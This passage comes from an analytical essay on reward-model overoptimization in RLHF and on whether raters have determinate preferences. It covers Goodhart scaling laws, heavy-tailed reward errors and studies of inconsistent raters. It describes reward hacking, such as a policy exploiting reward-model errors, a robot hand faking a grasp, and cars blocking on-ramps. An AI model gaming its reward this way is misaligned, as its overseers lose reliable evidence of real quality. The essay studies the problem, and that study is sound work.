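Here α describes the early benefit and β how quickly it erodes, with separate values for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

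Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less. A larger language model hardly changed where the gold score peaked. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given KL. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

KL is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A system could also adopt British spelling, which would increase the KL without affecting any score. Some small changes, on the other hand, can matter a great deal.

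Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length in training didn't reduce the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

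Fresh comparisons should help more. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula that replacing the reward model k times over the same total distance d adds βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. If both hold, Meta's practice of collecting new comparisons for each generation of its characters delays the decline, but it doesn't recover what selection loses to random noise.

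### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one, in which the gain over the starting system scales roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

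They derive this from a very simple model. Each possible response has a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come. The starting system picks responses without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The optimized system can use the comparisons in any way at all, provided its average KL from the starting system is at most K. Then

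gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has one half for each quantity inside the minimum. The half about K uses a standard inequality that limits how far a change of distribution can raise an average. Write R for the reward of the chosen response. For any positive number t,

t × gain ≤ K + log(average of e^(t(R − μ)) under the starting system).

Because the starting system ignores reward, the last term is at most t²σ²/2, as for a single normal draw. Dividing by t gives

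gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The part of the bound that involves M comes from counting responses. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM suit a given prompt on average. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The system therefore can't do better than someone who knows the exact reward of every suitable response in the comparisons and picks the best, or picks an unknown one if they are all below μ. This is like picking the highest of about 1 + 2pM options, and the same choice-of-t argument shows that the highest of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

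When both budgets are large, a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of this limit. The developer uses the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, the system then draws about e^K suitable responses from the ranked set and returns the highest-ranked one. This also works if the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, because each response's share of wins averages over many comparisons.

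When σ and p are both 1, the limit set by the data is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from the Llama family and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen family. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. For each learned model, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n. They also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same responses according to the learned reward.

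When the labels always favored the response with the higher gold score, a linear function of √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks. With Bradley–Terry noise, which changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 percent. For the smallest reward model under best-of-n without noise, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, √M explained 80.3 percent and M explained 57.1 percent.

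If this is right, more comparisons help very little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40 percent. Ignoring constants, doubling a gain that is limited by the data requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need 10^12.

That number depends heavily on the formula. A line in log M, without the square root, fit the smallest reward model about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With that formula, the developer would need only a million comparisons. The square root fit the larger reward models better when the labels were noiseless, but 10^12 comparisons is still more than three million times the largest data set tested. The estimate also ignores the fitted lines' intercept, which could change the answer considerably.

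The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the theoretical model behind it. In that model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, so a system gains nothing from responses that nobody compared. But the learned reward models did well on the test responses, all of which were new, by generalizing from features. The theoretical model represents this generalization only through p, a rough measure of how useful comparisons for one prompt are for another. The formula also describes the highest gain available, which a developer can't locate without a gold reward model.

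The model also leaves out the fall after the peak. To show that the limit is attainable, Aouad and colleagues score each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. This score already accounts for luck, so the gold reward an optimized system earns equals, on average, the scores of its responses. A developer who computed these expectations correctly could never overoptimize, but computing them correctly requires correct assumptions about how the labels arise. If the labels come from someone who mistakes confidence for accuracy, and the developer assumes a Bradley–Terry rater, the expectations will be wrong.

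### When pressure is harmless and when it is ruinous

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing a learned or handwritten reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting system. They expect a usable reward to be at least positively correlated with the true one over the starting system's behavior. Call this correlation ρ. Let G be the gain in true reward and Ĝ the gain in learned reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the starting system. They prove that

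G ≥ (1/ρ) × (Ĝ − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures distance from the starting system. It is the average of P(y)/Q(y) − 1 over the optimized system's responses.

If optimization raises the learned reward by 1 standard deviation at a χ² of 2, and ρ is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.43 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward won't fall by more than 0.45. A better reward model therefore allows more optimization. The theorem gives no guarantee for the rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy if the system gives only two answers, one accurate and hedged and the other wrong and confident. The correlation is then −1, so any increase in the learned reward lowers the true reward.

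χ² grows much faster than KL when a system favors responses it used to give very rarely. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely contributes its new probability times 999 to χ², but only its new probability times 6.9 to KL. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing χ². In their language model test, the starting system's true reward was 16.4. It fell to 9.2 after optimization without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best χ² penalty, so having a penalty mattered far more than which one it was.

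In a traffic simulation, researchers rewarded a few automated cars for the average speed of all vehicles. Average speed correlates well with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the drivers stuck on the ramps never finished their commutes. Measuring the correlation on ordinary driving couldn't have revealed this, because human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely.

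Far from ordinary behavior, the outcome of optimization depends on how common extreme errors in the learned reward are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting system, then for any target average reward, however high, some system reaches it while staying arbitrarily close to the starting system in KL divergence.

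Suppose a system raises its average reward by at least 10 by occasionally giving a response with an enormous score. Giving such responses 1 percent of the time is enough if they score above 1,000, and 0.001 percent is enough if they score above a million. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare these responses were before optimization.

| Starting chance of a reward above x | KL cost using scores above 1,000 | KL cost using scores above 1,000,000 |
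|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−x) (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in learned reward takes less KL divergence when the system targets more extreme scores. If those scores are errors, the system can earn a huge learned reward while being no more useful than before. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the change requires hardly any KL divergence. The developer can cap the scores, but a cap misinterprets what people want if what they want has no cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, where an investor cares very much whether a loss is large or enormous, but a capped reward gives both the same score.

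Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and value are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the average value without limit. They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and mostly found scores close to a normal distribution, although the results for one model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string they found 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible string, so they don't rule out ones with even higher scores.

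With light-tailed errors, it seems the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think they fell because the errors weren't independent of value, and give a small example of how such errors can do harm. Value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses exactly if their value is above 1 or below −1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the middling responses in between. The noise averages zero at every level of value, so the reward model is unbiased. But a score of 8 almost certainly belongs to a middling response with a large positive error, because a response that is really worth 8 is far rarer. As selection gets harsher, the average value of the selected responses tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better middling responses need smaller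 errors to reach a high score. The average still stops rising at 1, whereas with independent errors it would have grown without limit.

Real reward models may well have errors like this. They can give a high score to a smooth, confident answer with little substance, but may not be able to overrate a careful answer that meets the same standard of substance.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

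Both Gao et al. and Aouad et al. treated the gold reward as what people want and generated the labels from it. The labels therefore had no errors caused by false beliefs, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or by skimming long answers. Aouad et al. added noise to some labels, but it was exactly the kind the Bradley–Terry model assumes, which averages out, unlike errors from a false belief.

 

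In terms of the earlier decomposition, these experiments measure the distance from r̂ to the gold reward. They include sampling error, and some persistent error where a small network can't represent the gold scores. They leave out the distance from the gold reward to r_I, which contains everything the raters got wrong. The change in value for the people concerned is

gain in r_I = gain in gold reward − change in the average of (gold reward − r_I).

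The experiments measure only the first term on the right. In the earlier best-of-n example, a gold reward model trained on the rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy would have given steadily higher scores while the ideal value fell almost to zero.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend is a separate source of overoptimization, and cite a simulated robot hand that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. They add that reward models may resemble one another, so a gold model could share blind spots with the models it is supposed to check. Laidlaw and colleagues ran into a related problem in their language model test, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. They didn't train a system on the larger model for comparison because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization.

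So the published curves probably show better results than real raters would produce. The scaling law describes how quickly more comparisons help a system satisfy the source of the labels. With the first Sydney rater, the system would get better at telling her that the capital is Sydney. Researchers could study the effect of rater bias by adding a bias, such as a bonus for confidence, when they generate labels from the gold reward, then judging the optimized system by the unbiased gold reward.

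### Whether optimization creates error or multiplies it

Optimizing a system against a frozen reward model changes how often the system gives each response, but not how the model scores it, so r̂(y) − r_I(y) stays the same for every response y. On this view, optimization makes existing errors more frequent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position when it lists "optimization amplification" as one of three forces behind reward hacking, separate from the information lost when developers compress human aims into a score.

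Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that overrating every response by the same amount does no harm, because this only shifts the zero point of the scores. More generally, if the errors all lie within a range of width w, optimization can't change the average error by more than w√(KL/2).

Wahi also gives an example with five possible outputs, whose true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The starting system gives them 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 percent of the time. One flawed reward gives its highest scores to the last two outputs, which are poor but rare. Another gives its highest score to the first, which is worthless but common. Best-of-n then produces these average true values:

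| n | Flaw in rare outputs | Flaw in a common output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | almost 0 |

Both columns use the same starting system and method, so the difference comes from where the errors are. The error in rare outputs produces the familiar rise and fall, while the error in a common output does damage immediately, without the system moving to unfamiliar responses.

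Optimization can still arguably be called a source of error, rather than just a multiplier of it, because selection can turn harmless noise into a systematic overestimate. In the example with 100 responses, the average error was zero before selection and 1.77 afterward. A developer who had checked the reward model on a random sample of responses would have found no bias.

"Multiplier" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because selection changes which errors count. But the 1.77 came from individual errors that existed before selection, and a reward model without them would have caused no loss. When the reward model is frozen, optimization makes the system's behavior diverge from what people want without moving r̂ any further from r_I.

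Once the reward model learns from the optimized system, optimization can create new error in the reward model as well as multiply existing error. New comparisons then contain the responses that optimization favored, and the changed mix of responses can move r_∞ when the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified. Wang and colleagues argue that systems and their evaluators can settle into shared blind spots this way instead of removing them. Optimization can also move r_I, as when a system's alarming news digests lead a reader to prefer alarming news.

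## When several interpretations fit a person equally well

All the errors described so far are distances from r_I, a single reward function that represents one person's preferences. But even an interpreter who knows every non-mental fact about a person may find several interpretations that fit equally well, in which case there is no single r_I to measure from.

Interpretationists have mostly accepted that several interpretations can fit a person equally well. Byrne notes that Dennett and Davidson both hold versions of W. V. Quine's indeterminacy thesis, the view that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person believes or wants. Byrne thinks the ideal interpreter should then attribute an indeterminate attitude instead of picking one of the candidates.

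Indeterminacy is different from ignorance. A developer who doesn't know whether a rater likes jokes can find out by showing her some. But if her preference is indeterminate, the interpreter knows how she would react to any joke in any circumstances, and those reactions still don't favor one answer. How often this happens is an empirical question, and psychologists have long collected evidence that many preferences are less settled than they look.

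### Choosing one bet and bidding more for the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. Participants chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. The experiment had three versions, with 261 male undergraduates, which varied whether the price was for buying or selling and whether participants played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage. People who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

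Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about these two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36, for 1,600 points | 25/36, for 150 points | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36, for 400 points | 1/36, for 100 points | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose B over A all three times and bid more for A all three times, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes. But if he would trade on these terms, somebody could sell him A for 500 points, let him swap it for B, and buy B back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 100 fewer points.

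Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people work out their answers. A bidder starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, so the 1,600 points raise the bid for A. Someone choosing between bets has no natural starting point. Lichtenstein and Slovic add that this needn't be considered irrational. They also found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so the effect isn't limited to students in a laboratory.

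On the revealed-preference reading, the student has one preference when choosing and another when bidding. An interpreter who wants to know which bet he prefers overall could consider how he would react to noticing the conflict. If he would always lower his bid for A, the bids were probably the mistake. But suppose he would lower the bid if someone called the bid odd, and change his choice if someone called the choice odd. Then he might prefer B and overprice long shots, or he might prefer A and get cautious when he has to choose. Each interpretation explains his behavior with one preference and one quirk, and it is hard to see what further fact about him would favor either.

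Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes the view that people often construct their preferences as they are asked about them, and asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings of the same options. An interpretationist can answer that they exist to the extent that the best interpretations agree. On both interpretations of the student, he would rather have either bet than nothing, and the interpretations differ only on which bet he prefers.

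A reward model fitted to his choices would rank B above A, while one fitted to his bids would rank A above B. More data of either kind would only make the developer more confident in the ranking that kind of data already supports.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that human feedback on language models has the same problem. They sort raters' responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from a rater who has no preference but must answer anyway. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as the rater misunderstanding it. The last kind is a genuine preference, which may still be weakly formed.

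They searched PRISM for cases where one rater had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt on different occasions, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44 and sorted them by hand.

| Kind of response | Example | Scores from one rater | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
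| Measurement artifact | A reply that repeated the user's question word for word | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 |

These cases don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent. In a broader search, they looked at 683 pairs in which one rater had scored answers to very similar prompts, and found 136 that were inconsistent. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, so in the rest the rater may have thought one answer was better.

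The label "non-attitude" also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They applied it largely where they couldn't think of a preference that the scores might express, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk received it. PRISM's raters were judging replies in conversations, and an interpreter would want to see the rest of each conversation, since a cheerful offer of help might please a rater the first time but irritate her the third time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

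Their second test used PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The researchers found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of them equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7 percent of cases, a rater's two scores for one of these three pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in other technical terms. In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly worse, but about 8 percent of the time raters scored the worse request as less harmful by at least 15 points.

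Ghafouri and colleagues treat the reactor scores as an example of a constructed preference. But the rater may firmly oppose helping anyone cause a nuclear accident and not have recognized the second request as dangerous. Her preference would then be settled, and only her belief about the request would vary with the wording. The first wording averaged 80 points across raters and the second 65, so many people seem to have found the second less alarming. An interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together and can distinguish these two explanations, whereas a consistency test shows only that the scores differ.

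Consistency is weak evidence in the other direction too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another always take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass every test that repeats a question, but the developer would be combining answers to different questions. The student with the two bets would also pass, because his conflict appears only when the question changes from choosing to bidding.

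### What happens without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' main result is that filtering out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equally large and rated the same requests, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by half that, or about 6.6 points.

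For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6 percent may count the flips from both halves. If so, there were about 150 requests, and filtering out the less consistent raters flipped about 11 percent of the verdicts. Small panels also vary by chance. If 55 percent of raters consider a request harmful, a random panel of five will have a majority for "harmless" 41 percent of the time. Repeating the draw averages out some of this variation, but the fairest comparison would be with removing half of the raters at random.

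More importantly, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's harm ratings varied across different requests on a theme, such as privacy, not by contradictory answers to the same request. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for a particular child's personal details, while another gives 90 to everything about privacy. The first rater counts as less consistent on this theme, although she may simply be drawing finer distinctions. This could partly explain why "consistent" raters judged requests more harmful on average, since someone who rates a whole theme near the top of the scale has little room to vary.

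The study gives developers good reason to worry that verdicts about harm depend on which raters they count and how the request was phrased, but it doesn't establish that the raters had no preferences. By the same measure, most raters varied less within a theme than in random groupings of their ratings, so their judgments had some structure. For an interpretationist, a rater lacks a preference between two responses only if the best interpretations of everything she does and would do don't settle which she prefers. Two conflicting scores are a small part of that evidence, and they could reflect a careless slip, a change of mind or a firm preference that she had trouble applying.

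Developers can reply that inconsistency is harmless because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They think that if someone picks a over b in 75 percent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference for a. But the percentage depends on which contexts the developer includes.

A rater comparing a neutral answer about Kanye West with an opinionated one might pick the neutral answer 80 percent of the time when she has balance in mind and 20 percent of the time when she has evasiveness in mind. If she thinks of each equally often, the learned gap is zero. If the instructions mention balance and she therefore thinks of it 90 percent of the time, she picks the neutral answer 74 percent of the time, and the gap becomes about 1.05 in favor of that answer. Instructions that warned against dodging questions could reverse the gap,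 much as changing the order on the screen did for the rater who picks the first satisfactory answer.

### Error relative to a set

If a person's preferences are partly indeterminate, we can replace r_I with the set of all the best interpretations of her. A reward model's ranking of two responses is determinately right if every interpretation in the set agrees with it, and determinately wrong if every one ranks them the other way. If the interpretations disagree with each other, the pair is open, and neither order is an error. Some philosophers treat vague words similarly, holding that a man is definitely bald if he counts as bald on every reasonable way of drawing the line.

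Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a short story. Response A is frank, B is gentle, and C summarizes the plot without giving an opinion. A rater cares about both candor and kindness, and nothing about her determines which matters more. Two interpretations of her are therefore tied for best. One ranks the responses A, B, C, and the other ranks them B, A, C. The reward model ranks them A, C, B, even though both interpretations put C last.

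| Pair | First interpretation prefers | Second interpretation prefers | Reward model prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | Open |
| A and C | A | A | A | Right |
| B and C | B | B | C | Wrong |

The model is therefore still mistaken about B and C, even though the rater is undecided between A and B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, and this rater shows one way that assumption could fail. An interpreter can say a lot about what she values without being able to say whether she prefers A or B.

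A reward model can also get the size of a gap wrong. Suppose the interpretations, in a common unit, put B above C by between 1 and 3 points. A learned gap of 2 is not an error, but a learned gap of −0.5 is at least 1.5 points too low. Indeterminacy affects only the persistent error. It doesn't change claims about sampling error or the overoptimization curves, because neither measures a distance from r_I.

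Checking pairs one at a time can miss an error. Suppose a second user sends in a similar story. The interpretation that puts candor first ranks the frank answer higher for both stories, and the one that puts kindness first ranks the gentle answer higher for both. If the reward model scores the frank answer higher for one story and the gentle answer higher for the other, it isn't determinately wrong about either pair. But the two rankings together match neither interpretation, so the model has misinterpreted her unless the stories differ in some way that matters to her.

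Many of the earlier claims of divergence still hold after this change. An interpretation on which the first Sydney rater just likes answers that name Sydney would agree with the reward model, and including it in the set would make the pair open. But it isn't among the best interpretations, because it can't explain why she would switch to Canberra after seeing an atlas. The patient's preference for having the spoon at her mouth is also unaffected. For the rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy, it is determinate that the accurate answer should rank higher, but the exact error of −2.5 is determinate only if the interpretations agree on how much she values accuracy.

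Other claims become weaker. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ on whether "love" ranks above "success" as the greatest thing ever. One of them must be wrong about a rater only if she has a settled view. Many people probably don't, and for them neither ranking is an error.

### Doing without true values

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Steiner questions the idea of true values more radically. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimizes for it. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner recalls trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of trash they brought. The dolphins learned to tear trash into smaller pieces.

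People usually describe such a failure as a gap between a proxy and the true values behind it. Steiner thinks this description works in easy cases, where humans are just mistaken about what their incentive will produce. It doesn't work in general, because humans are physical systems, and inferring their preferences requires choosing how to model them. Even the exact state of someone's brain might allow several acceptable models. Steiner therefore proposes a relative version of Goodhart's law, in which optimization drives one set of inferred values away from other reasonable sets. On this view, a developer should aim for anywhere in what Steiner calls the "fuzzy blob" of values that an observer could attribute to people, rather than look for the true values.

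Steiner also holds that a system needn't combine these models as if one of them were the true one. Suppose five acceptable models of a user all score an ordinary response 10. Four of them score a bizarre response 0, and the fifth scores it 100. A system that treats the five as equally likely guesses about the true model gives the bizarre response an average of 20 and picks it. If there is no true model, the system has no such reason to average. Steiner would prefer that the system avoid cases where the models disagree, because there the notion of what the person prefers is breaking down.

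An obvious reply is that if there are no true values to compare a model with, we need another standard for calling it wrong. Comparing models with one another shows only that they disagree, not which is wrong. The function fitted to the first Sydney rater's choices is itself a set of inferred values, and if it counts as much as any other, we can say only that it differs from the rest.

Steiner's standard is how people want others to model them, including which of their preferences they endorse and how they would resolve conflicts between those preferences. An observer has to infer these wishes from behavior too, so the standard is partly self-referential, which Steiner accepts. An interpretationist would instead ask whether a model satisfies principles such as fit and humanity. The two standards will often agree, since few people want others to mistake their factual errors for their wishes,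 but they can differ. For example, a man may want others to see him as more generous than he acts or would act. An interpreter would include that wish among his desires without having to believe he is that generous.

The interpretationist standard seems better for identifying errors, because under it people's hopes about themselves don't determine what they prefer. Steiner's standard is more useful for deciding what to do about an open pair, which the interpreter can't settle. Under both standards, some interpretations will be borderline acceptable, so some claims that a model is in error will be borderline too.

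### One precise score for an open question

A reward model gives each response a single number, so it cannot leave open which of two responses is better. Either one scores higher or they tie, and a tie also misrepresents an open question. Suppose a frank answer and a gentle answer tie, and a developer corrects a typo in the frank one, which raises its score by 0.1. The frank answer is now ahead. But if one interpretation of the rater puts the frank answer 1 point ahead and another puts it 1 point behind, the correction changes these gaps to 1.1 and −0.9, and the interpretations still disagree about which answer is better. A person who was exactly indifferent would prefer the frank answer once the typo was fixed, but a person torn between candor and kindness might not.

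Whether the precise score is a fault depends on how the developer uses it. A chatbot has to say something about the short story. If the pair is open, neither a frank answer nor a gentle one goes against the rater's preferences, so the developer can use the score as an arbitrary way to choose. But the developer would be wrong to treat the score as evidence that the rater prefers frank answers, because her preference is determinately unsettled.

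Optimization makes that mistake easier to overlook. Even a small gap in learned reward can lead a system that used to give both answers to give almost only the frank one, which can look like the result of a strong preference among raters. This doesn't violate the preferences of a rater who is torn between candor and kindness, because that rater has no determinate preference between the two answers. But the developer has settled an open question for every user, perhaps without noticing that it was open.

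A developer could train several reward models and mark the pairs they disagree on, but this would confuse indeterminacy with a shortage of data. The models might disagree about jokes only because the comparisons left them out. They might also agree on a pair that has no determinate answer, if every rater saw the same instructions. Repeating some questions, rewording others, and asking for both choices and ratings would be more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items adds about 5 percent to the cost of annotation. Repeated items would reveal raters who answer almost at random, but wouldn't distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

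For the short story, the system could also ask the user whether she wants a frank opinion or a gentle one. She may never have thought about it, and may decide only because she was asked. If she says "frank" and would stand by it, the best interpretations of her now agree, and a reward model that still ranks the gentle answer higher for her is wrong.
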